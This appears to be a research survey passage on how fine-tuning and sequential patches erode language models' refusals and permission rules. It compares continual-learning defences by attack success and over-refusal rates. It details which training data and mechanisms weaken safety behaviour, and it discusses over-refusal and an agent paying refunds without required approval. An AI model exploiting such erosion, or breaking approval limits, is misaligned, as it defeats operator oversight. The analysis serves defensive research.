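total loss = task loss + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is the original hidden state and h′ is the state after the learned adjustment. P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, so the penalty leaves the model free to change in other ways. The attack success rate was 41% with no penalty (λ = 0), 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, while the score on useful tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and then 0.749. Because only λ differed between these runs, they are good evidence that movement along the refusal directions contributes to the weakening of refusals. However, the paper's main analysis of drift used ten harmful training examples, so it applies more directly to a deliberate attack than to a harmless patch.

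Cao and colleagues found where the change from harmless training occurs. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They applied the same probe, without retraining it, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last marker before the answer begins, the median gap between them was 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The more harmful requests a fine-tuned model carried out, the smaller this gap tended to be.

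The hidden states at the end of the request had also moved, by about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request. But this movement didn't bring harmful and harmless requests closer together along the direction the probe uses. Drift alone is therefore a poor sign of weakened refusals. An engineer would have to measure it at the right position and in the directions that matter for refusal.

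In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. Some of the models then had attack success rates as high as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers copied hidden states between the original and updated models, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model leaned towards refusing or complying. Copying states in the final layers had the most influence. In the updated model, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

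These findings are largely consistent. The model computes the first token of its answer at the marker where the probe's gap shrinks, and the first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses. The studies differ on how deep in the network the change appears. Cao and colleagues could see it by the middle layers in five of their eight models, but that is compatible with a decision that becomes final only near the output.

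### Which training examples do the damage

If a few examples caused most of the loss, an operator could remove them. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Dolly's 15,000 examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They calculated the size of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly that example would change the original model's weights. They then trained separate copies of the model on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 near the median, and 3,000 chosen at random.

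The attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the large-gradient examples, to 12.7% with the random ones and to 5.8% with those near the median. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, with 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%. Large-gradient examples were disproportionately harmful, but the random sample did more than half as much damage and the near-median examples did some, so removing the worst fifth would not make the data safe.

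The damaging examples looked innocuous, and many asked the model to classify something or answer a closed question. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group. The original model tends to reply at length, so a one-word target produces a large error. This may be related to the finding about first tokens, because the first five tokens make up nearly half of an 11-token answer but little of a long one. That link is conjecture, and it does not fit well with the mild effect of MedQA, whose questions are multiple-choice.

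Bach and colleagues also trained models on four tasks in a row: Dolly, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. With ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 36.7% across the four stages. Choosing examples near the median gradient reduced it to 10.2%, while choosing them at random reduced it only to 31.1%. Capping the size of every gradient gave 31.2%, so the choice of examples mattered more than the size of the steps. The selection method required 51% more computation.

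Guo and colleagues dispute that a few bad examples are the main cause. They compared random examples with those whose gradients conflicted most and least with safety, and all three sets broke refusals to a similar degree. This doesn't strictly contradict the other study, which ranked examples by gradient size rather than conflict. Refusals also collapsed so severely in Guo and colleagues' tests that there may have been little room for the sets to differ. Still, filtering a dataset doesn't prove that an update is safe.

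### Refusal circuits that shift

Another possibility is that continued training changes the parts of the model responsible for refusals. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for refusal circuits, small sets of connected neurons that can produce a refusal on their own. They found such circuits even in base models, which refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests before any safety training. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons.

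Removing the circuit from Llama-3-8B raised its attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 48% to 91%. Removing an equal number of random neurons had much less effect, so the circuit contributes to refusal. The isolated circuits also refused every harmful request in a separate test, but a circuit that refused all requests, harmful or not, would get the same score.

The researchers then followed the circuit through safety training. Consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) shared 98% of their circuit at first, but only 78% after 20 checkpoints. However, separate searches of the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average. A model therefore has several ways to produce a refusal, and the search can find any of them.

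This is the weakest of the explanations for damage from later patches, because the circuits shifted while the model was learning to refuse rather than during a later patch. The removal experiment shows that a circuit matters, but it doesn't show that a harmless update would disturb it. Because the circuits are redundant, an engineer who tries to protect an approval rule by freezing the neurons behind it might miss other neurons that the agent also uses.

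### Editing one fact at a time

Model editing is a much more precise way to patch a model than fine-tuning on thousands of examples. It calculates a change to the weights that replaces a single stored fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential editor called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats a matrix W in one of the model's middle layers as a lookup table. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value Wk contains what the model has stored about it.

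To store a new value v\* for the key k\*, ROME looks for a new matrix that returns v\* for that key and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the desired value and the current one. The matrix C summarises which keys occur in a large sample of ordinary text, and it steers the change away from directions that other facts use heavily.

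The formula also shows why one edit can affect another fact. In the simplest case, all keys have length 1 and C is the same in every direction. An edit then changes the value for another key by the size of the edit times the overlap between the two keys. If the overlap is 0.1, the other value shifts by a tenth of the edit, which is probably too little to alter an answer. After 100 such edits, the total shift is about the size of one whole edit if the individual shifts point in random directions, and ten times that if they all point the same way.

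Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli observed this kind of decline in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), after applying long series of edits with ROME and a related editor, MEMIT. The models gradually forgot facts from earlier edits and became worse at other tasks, then deteriorated abruptly. With ROME, a single edit could disable the model. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli later traced these sudden collapses to irregularities in ROME's code and avoided them with a corrected version.

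Newer editing methods can make more edits before the model degrades. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts each edit to directions that a sample of existing knowledge hardly uses, so the values for that sample stay almost unchanged. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that earlier methods fitted each new fact too closely and made the edited matrix grow disproportionately. They stopped each edit earlier and limited that growth, which let them make 10,000 edits in sequence while largely preserving the model's performance on other tasks.

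Cumulative damage therefore depends partly on how the editor is engineered. But these editors protect what their samples and tests contain, mostly facts and general abilities, so they too may leave a rare approval rule unprotected. Such a rule also fits poorly in a lookup table because it depends on the amount and the type of customer, not on a single subject.

### Erased or overridden?

When a model stops showing an old behaviour, its operator needs to know whether the behaviour is gone or the model can still produce it. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning might cause catastrophic forgetting of safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with refusing, but they did not test which explanation was right.

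The probe results show that fine-tuning did not erase the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Even a version of Ministral-8B that carried out 91.7% of the harmful requests retained it. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The layer-by-layer measurements by Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they show that the refusal signal was still present but outweighed by a stronger one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that similar information persists even while a model is writing a harmful answer. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn reveals a clear internal signal of harm, which gets clearer as the answer gets longer.

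Recovery experiments seem to support the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples could restore refusals, and that starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the attack success rate without changing the weights. They conclude that the relevant knowledge had survived.

The phrase is weak evidence for that conclusion because a similar opening cut harmful answers by far more than half in the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training to preserve. Quick relearning is also ambiguous. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and a few examples might strengthen that tendency instead of reviving what safety training added. A fairer test would give the same examples to a base model and check whether it takes longer to learn to refuse.

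Adding safety examples to the training data doesn't always fully restore refusals either. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing in safety examples lowered it to 21.8% with 250 examples and 19.7% with 500. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate.

On balance, a model still appears to recognize harm after harmless fine-tuning, but that recognition leads less reliably to refusal. This still counts as forgetting. The remaining knowledge should make the model easier to repair, but until someone repairs it, its users face the same risk as if it had lost that knowledge.

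### From refusals to approval rules

Nearly all these experiments use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the weights to inspect hidden states or remove neurons. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the main exception, and it dates from 2023. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost less than the smallest one, but comparing a few models can't establish how the largest commercial systems would respond.

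The tests are also simpler than an agent's work. Most consist of a single request and a written answer, which is often short. Cao and colleagues, for example, stopped each answer after 128 tokens. Automatic judges then classify whether the model complied. An agent may make ten harmless tool calls before it reaches the one that needs approval, and by then it may also have lost earlier context.

Unlike a refusal, a permission boundary also requires the model to recognise something other than harm. A request for help with a bank robbery is harmful whoever makes it, but a $900 refund is harmless, and whether the agent may pay it depends on the customer and the current rule. The internal signal of harm that survives fine-tuning would not help the agent decide. It would need to retain the distinction between household and business buyers, which has probably appeared in far fewer of its training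 examples.

This difference could make the approval rule more or less fragile than a refusal. The agent can read the rule in its instructions each time, so it doesn't rely entirely on what earlier training left in the weights. Narrow task data also usually did less harm than general instruction data. But training on business refunds rewards the action that the household rule forbids, whereas Alpaca doesn't teach a model how to rob banks.

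## Experiments with continual-learning methods: what they protect and at what cost

Continual-learning methods are meant to prevent this damage by adding information about the old behaviour to each training update, such as an estimate of which weights matter to it or examples of it. Several of these methods greatly reduce the loss of refusals to harmful requests that follows fine-tuning on harmless data. But the method that reduced this loss most in a recent comparison also made a model refuse two-thirds of a set of difficult but harmless requests.

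### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), drawing on evidence that the mammalian brain protects the connections that hold earlier knowledge. The training loss becomes:

total loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

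Here wᵢ is a weight, wᵢ,old is its value after the earlier training, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

To estimate importance, an engineer runs the trained model on the old examples and computes:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²

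The derivative measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the probability of answer y to input x. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count alike. Averaging these squares gives the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. The diagonal covers each weight separately, so it misses weights that matter only in combination. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* explains that the calculation is done at the end of each training step and requires another pass over the data.

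The estimate can therefore become outdated, and it may be too low for a rule that the agent follows reliably. If the agent can only ask for approval or pay, Fᵢ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of asking. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.02 when p is 98%. As later patches weaken the rule, Fᵢ rises for the weights behind it, but the penalty uses the old values until someone recalculates them.

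The strength of the penalty involves the trade-off described earlier, which Yu and colleagues express as a bound:

increase in old loss ≤ (c/2λ²) gᵀM⁻¹g

As before, g is the gradient of the new loss. M contains the importance weights, and c is a constant chosen so that cM is at least as large as the curvature of the old loss in every direction. The update is −(K + λM)⁻¹g, where K is the curvature of the new loss. When λ is large, the update shrinks in proportion to 1/λ and the bound on forgetting shrinks in proportion to 1/λ².

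The two-weight model from the theory section shows the trade-off in numbers. Its old loss has curvatures of 4 and 0.1. Suppose the new task's loss is lowest when both weights have moved by 1 and has a curvature of 1 in both directions. Suppose also that the importance estimates are exact.

| Penalty strength λ | Rise in old loss | Fall in new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
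| 10 | 0.014 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.09 |

A mild penalty is a good tradeoff here, since λ = 1 prevents 94% of the damage and gives up about a third of the new learning. But most of the remaining learning comes from the second weight, which hardly matters to the old task. If the new task depended mainly on the first weight, the company would have to choose between the two behaviours.

A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, which shares the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on simple image tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. Results on language models have been uneven. In Bach and colleagues' four-task sequence, EWC lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 44.2% to 40.2%. On a second test, HarmBench, Llama did slightly worse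 with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%), though the results varied by more than that difference. When Yu and colleagues applied a similar penalty to models that trained themselves on three medical subjects, accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.4 points.

A long series of patches creates a further problem. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that EWC becomes worse at preserving performance on old tasks as their number grows, and attributes this to weight saturation. Each task marks more weights as important, which leaves fewer free to change.

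### Replay and distillation

Training on stored examples avoids the need to guess which weights matter. Supervised replay trains the model to give the stored answer, while distillation trains it to reproduce the output scores its earlier version gave on the same example.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated these effects with one formula:

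total loss = task loss + β × replay loss + α × distillation loss

The replay loss is low when the model gives the stored answers a high probability. The distillation loss is the average squared difference between the current and original models' logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The researchers set α and β each to 0 or 1 to compare ordinary training, supervised replay, distillation, and replay and distillation combined.

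The researchers trained chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples each: completing code, summarising texts in German and answering science questions. The protected versions also used the same 500 stored examples during every task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer.

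Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested ordinary training and the combined method in all six task orders, and compared all four settings in three of those orders. They measured attack success with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. They measured over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 500 from OR-Bench-hard and 250 from XSTest.

Ordinary training weakened refusals in all six training orders. The average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. With only the order changed, Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%.

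The effect of an update can depend heavily on the updates before it. Training on the science questions raised Llama's attack success rate by 4.6 points when it was the first task. When it was the third, the rate rose by 12.9 points in one order and 21.7 in the other. A company that had tested this update only on the original model would have greatly underestimated the damage in those two sequences. This fits the theoretical argument that patches can do more harm in series than each does alone. However, a later update can also undo some of the harm. In one order, training on code as the last task lowered Mistral's rate from 72.9% to 57.9%, which was still above its starting point.

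The next table gives the average results over the three orders in which the researchers compared all four settings.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal (OR-Bench-hard) | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal (OR-Bench-hard) | Llama: over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
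| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Supervised replay made Mistral far safer than it was before any of the training, but the model then refused 66.4% of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation left both its safety and its refusal rate on those requests close to where they started.

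The formula suggests why. The distillation loss starts at zero because the current model is identical to the original, and it affects the weights only once the new task changes the model's outputs. The replay loss starts above zero because the original model gives the stored refusals a probability of less than 100%. Training therefore keeps making refusals more likely, and this spreads to requests outside the stored set, including harmless ones.

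Distillation also preserves the earlier model's faults. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored only requests that the original model had handled correctly. But keeping Mistral close to its old outputs on these examples seems to have kept it close to them on other requests too, so it still carried out many of the harmful requests it had carried out before. Llama's main fault was over-refusal, which distillation also preserved.

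A company can adjust the balance between over-refusal and attack success by changing the mix of stored examples. In two orders on Mistral, replacing the combined method's 70:30 mix with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points and raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

### What the task scores missed

The scores on the three tasks showed none of these differences. Mistral's final code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four settings. Average forgetting on the earlier tasks was at most 1.2 points with replay or distillation and 2.3 points without them. The task tests contained neither harmful requests nor harmless ones that looked suspicious, so a team that relied on them would have seen four almost equally good models.

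Measuring over-refusal alone would have been misleading too. Ordinary training reduced Llama's over-refusal from 72.4% to 11.1%, which looks like an improvement, but it also raised the attack success rate from 5.8% to 38.3%.

An engineer could not have chosen the safest version by looking at the model's internal refusal direction. In Mistral, distillation barely changed this direction, leaving a similarity of 0.976 to the original, where 1 means identical. Supervised replay and unprotected training rotated it by similar amounts, with similarities of 0.718 and 0.737, but supervised replay had the lowest attack success rate and unprotected training had the highest. In Llama, removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay, so something else must produce most of the refusals after supervised replay. A method that preserves the original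 direction may therefore preserve the original behaviour without making the model safe.

The difference between replay and distillation appeared again with three random seeds and in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B. It is less certain how this difference would change with larger models, longer series of updates or a different number of stored examples. Automatic judges produced all the safety scores, and the researchers did not check them against human ratings.

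Replay can at least save training time. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models, with 6 million parameters, first on English and then on Spanish. Without replay, a high learning rate in the second stage caused more forgetting. With replay, the model could learn Spanish quickly at a high rate without the extra forgetting. The paper also studies replay examples generated by the model itself, which could help a company that has no access to the original training data. For a rare permission boundary, however, the company would have to prompt the model for relevant cases. If only 1% of the generated conversations involved large household refunds, a sample of 500 would include about five.

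### Projecting the update

Another use for stored examples is to remove the part of an update that conflicts with them. A method called A-GEM calculates two gradients, g from the new task and s from the stored safety examples. If gᵀs is negative, the update that improves the new task would also make the model worse on the stored examples. A-GEM then replaces g with:

g − (gᵀs / sᵀs)s

For example, if g = (3, 1) and s = (−1, 1), then gᵀs = −2 and the formula gives (2, 2). This new direction is at right angles to s, so a very small step along it leaves the average loss on the stored examples unchanged. Larger steps can still increase that loss because of curvature, and performance on a rare case can get worse even if the average doesn't change.

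Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared this method with several others after a single harmless update. They first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, then fine-tuned it to solve mathematics problems, classify film reviews or write code. A-GEM and distillation on stored examples used a safety set 5% the size of the task data. A method called learning without forgetting needed no stored examples, because it matched the earlier model's internal states on the new task's inputs.

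| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after film reviews | Film-review score | Attack success after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 1.6% | 95.4 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
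| Distillation on stored examples | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |

The two methods that used stored examples kept attack success below 2% and lowered task scores by at most 2.8 points. EWC's penalty was too weak for maths training, where much of the damage remained, and so restrictive on the code task that the score fell by more than half.

A commercial chat model would probably benefit less than these results suggest. Training on the same kind of maths problems usually did much less harm in the experiments on released chat models. The base model in this study had received only brief safety training, which later updates may undo more easily.

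Alssum and colleagues also made 10% of the fine-tuning data deliberately harmful. With 50 stored examples, distillation kept the attack success rate after maths training to 3.5%, compared with 2.3% with 250. In this harder setting, the distilled models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% without protection. The comparison does not include the model before fine-tuning, so some of that over-refusal may come from the original safety training.

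Learning without forgetting had much lower over-refusal, at 1.4% to 3.0%. But its reported attack success rates are the same with and without the harmful data on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error. When the harmful share increased to 20%, its attack success rate after maths training rose to 55.6%, while distillation on stored examples stayed at 3.5%.

A company can also apply projection after training has finished. SafeLoRA subtracts a base model's weights from those of its chat version. The difference, V, represents what instruction and safety training changed. Where the direction of a later update ΔW differs too much from V, SafeLoRA replaces the update with VVᵀΔW/‖V‖, in which ‖V‖ is the overall size of V.

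Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried this on their unprotected models. Llama's attack success rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its over-refusal rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's attack success rate rose slightly at the same setting, though a stricter setting lowered it from 77.5% to 50.4% in one task order. The researchers did not measure how much these corrections reduced task performance.

### Separate adapters and sparse updates

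LoRA keeps new learning partly separate by storing it in an added matrix BA beside the original matrix W. The retailer could train an adapter for business refunds and load it only for business buyers, so household requests would still use the old weights. But if the harness mistook a household customer for a business, it would send the request to a model that had learned mostly to pay refunds.

O-LoRA keeps all the adapters active and tries to make them respond to different directions in the input:

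W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, with A₁A₂ᵀ ≈ 0

The condition protects the first adapter from the second. It does not directly protect safety behaviour stored in W, and it does not constrain the first adapter, because no adapter comes before it. Even so, in Bach and colleagues' experiment, O-LoRA lowered the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 16.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 23.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. It also lowered average task performance by 3.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it by 4.6 on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

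Sparse updates change a much smaller part of the model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses memory layers, which use only a few of their many slots for each input. The method ranks the slots by how specifically the new data uses them and trains only the highest-ranked ones. On factual questions, it balanced learning and forgetting better than LoRA or training all the weights did.

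*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to already pretrained models. These models learned new facts with little forgetting, while fully fine-tuned models learned less and became much worse at mathematical reasoning. The best way to choose the slots varied between tasks. Facts suit this design because different facts can occupy different slots. Business and household refunds would probably share many slots, and neither paper tests a rule that applies to only one group of customers.

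### Choosing less damaging examples

Bach and colleagues' selection method needs no safety data. During training, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, calculates gradients for the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch closest to the median gradient. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 44.2% to 18.3%. On HarmBench, the rate fell from 27.8% to 5.0%, the lowest of the six methods they compared.

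Part of the improvement comes from training on less data, since training on a random selection also lowered the rate from 44.2% to 31.9%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer. It lowered Llama's rate to 13.3% but also reduced task performance by 1.9 points.

This method could prevent the agent from learning a rule change that the company wants. An agent that always asks for approval above $500 will make a large error on the first examples that show it paying a business buyer $900 without approval. Those examples are likely to have large gradients, so the filter may remove them, even though they teach the new limit. The agent would then keep the old rule, while its scores on ordinary refunds could still improve.

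### Training on the model's own outputs

Forgetting also depends on where the training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers itself, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call data on-policy when it comes from the current version of the model.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two approaches on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or number puzzles, then measured the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. A negative loss means an improvement.

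| Training task | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on the task | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on which comes first. Supervised training in effect minimises KL(target‖model), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer in the training data. The model must then move probability towards that answer, and may take some of it from old behaviour. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖target), which counts only answers that the model already produces. It can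 strengthen a suitable answer and leave unrelated behaviour mostly unchanged.

One simulation represented old knowledge and the new task as two peaks in a distribution. When the model had a separate peak available for each, supervised training lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak, while reinforcement learning kept that peak largely intact. When the model had only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more, with a loss of 0.70 compared with 0.64 for supervised training. Reinforcement learning also began to forget in the two-peak case when the new target was far from anything the model already did. Its advantage therefore depends on the model having a suitable behaviour to build on.

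Further experiments support the view that on-policy data reduces forgetting. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model made little difference in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement-learning method also forgot little. Supervised training on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. But having the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it, with less computation than full reinforcement learning.

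*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a related explanation, linking forgetting to the KL divergence between the original and updated models. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and this divergence. In one case, a model trained on its own initial answers had diverged less than one trained on another model's answers but had forgotten more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats output divergence as an incomplete explanation. It found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's original internal circuits, but the model learned to answer science questions more slowly.

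Forgetting may also come from the style of the training examples. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier in which several outputs can express the same correct answer. Supervised training also teaches the model to prefer the examples' wording, which can shift its decisions on older tasks even when every example is correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards all correct wordings equally avoids this shift in the model. The result covers only single-token answers and tasks that share one underlying rule, so it does not establish what happens in an agent.

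More recent evidence on language models is mixed. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that further reinforcement learning caused negligible loss of instruction-following in a family of reasoning models. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), however, followed individual problems during training and found losses in mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. Mixing earlier successful attempts back into training helped models keep a wider range of solutions. The two papers' results can both be true because an average score may stay the same or rise while a model loses the ability to solve particular problems.

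The comparison by Chen and colleagues also uses averages, which limits what it can show about safety. After training Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, they measured an average loss of 3.4 points across five other tasks. The average would be the same if one safety test had lost 17 points and the other four scores had not changed.

For the refund agent, the reward would matter more than the source of the answers. If the retailer rewarded it for satisfying customers quickly, it would sometimes pay a household $900 without asking and receive a high score. Reinforcement learning would then make that action more common, and its tendency to preserve unrelated behaviour would not protect the rule, because breaking the rule would be rewarded.

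### Keeping the right rules

A stored set of examples protects a permission boundary only if it contains suitable cases. The 500 examples in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment taught models to refuse harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect them to preserve an approval limit for refunds. The retailer would need examples of household refunds above $500 where the agent requests approval, smaller household refunds that it pays immediately, and business refunds on both sides of the $2,000 limit. With only the approval cases, the agent might start asking a supervisor to approve every $50 refund.

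The stored examples must also be updated when the rules change. If the retailer collected them before it introduced the business limit, some would show the agent asking for approval before paying a business buyer $900, and supervised replay would teach it the obsolete rule again during every update. An employee can correct those answers once the company knows which cases the new rule affects.

Distillation is harder to correct because the earlier model's output scores reflect the old rule. The retailer could leave out the affected cases or take the scores from a newer model that has learned the $2,000 limit. But the newer model may have forgotten something else, and distillation would preserve that loss.

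EWC gives the company even less control. It estimates how much each weight mattered to past behaviour as a whole, not to any particular rule. If the same weights support both refund limits, the penalty cannot protect the household limit while letting the business limit change. Recalculating the estimates on current cases would help only if the agent still followed the household limit at that point.

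## Simulated environments: safety limits when conditions change

The experiments on refusals mostly measured safety after an update was finished. With simulated robots and vehicles, researchers can count violations throughout training, change the conditions at a known moment and later change them back. These experiments use reinforcement learning with a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour.

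### Reward with a limit on cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, earns a reward r and incurs a cost c. Training looks for a policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

E is the average over many runs, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit on cost.

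For the refund agent, the reward could count resolved requests and the cost large household refunds paid without approval. If the limit were an average of two a week, an agent that paid none for nine weeks and 20 in the tenth would still comply. Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected total cost allows such bursts.

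The limit also applies only to the expectation calculated at the start of a run. If one conversation in a hundred leads to a situation where the agent always pays without asking, the expected number of breaches calculated at the start is 0.01. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a stricter condition, that the expected future cost must stay within a bound after every history the agent can reach.

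### Why an unchanged limit must be relearned

Three things can change in these problems, and the refund agent has faced all of them. A new payment tool changes the dynamics, meaning what happens when the agent acts. Business buyers bring a new task, and the $2,000 rule changes the safety limit. Sometimes a safety goal stays the same but needs a new concrete limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a car that must always avoid collisions but may need a longer following distance in dense traffic.

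An agent may need new behaviour to stay within a fixed limit when conditions change. A robot's policy, for example, controls speed only indirectly, by choosing how hard to turn each joint. During training it learns which joint movements keep an intact robot below a speed limit, but the same movements can produce a different speed after the robot loses a leg.

An agent can break a safety limit without forgetting anything. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Across eight algorithms, policies that met the safety requirements on the training patients often violated them on new patients, whose bodies responded differently. The researchers did not retrain the policies in between, so forgetting could not have caused the violations.

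### Robots that lose and regain limbs

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combined changing conditions with continued training. Their first robot, a two-legged "half-cheetah", earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 at every step above 3.21 metres per second. It trains for a million steps in each of these conditions:

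intact → no back leg → intact → no front leg → no back leg → intact → no front leg → intact

The second robot, a four-legged "ant", follows the same order but loses both back or both front legs. Its speed limit is 2.62 metres per second. The third robot is an arm that closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. Each task lasts two million steps. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on the table.

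Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) used drastic changes in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* because they had found, in an earlier version of the experiment, that an agent could learn a single policy for milder ones, such as a different mass or friction. Removing a back leg, by contrast, forces the half-cheetah to crawl.

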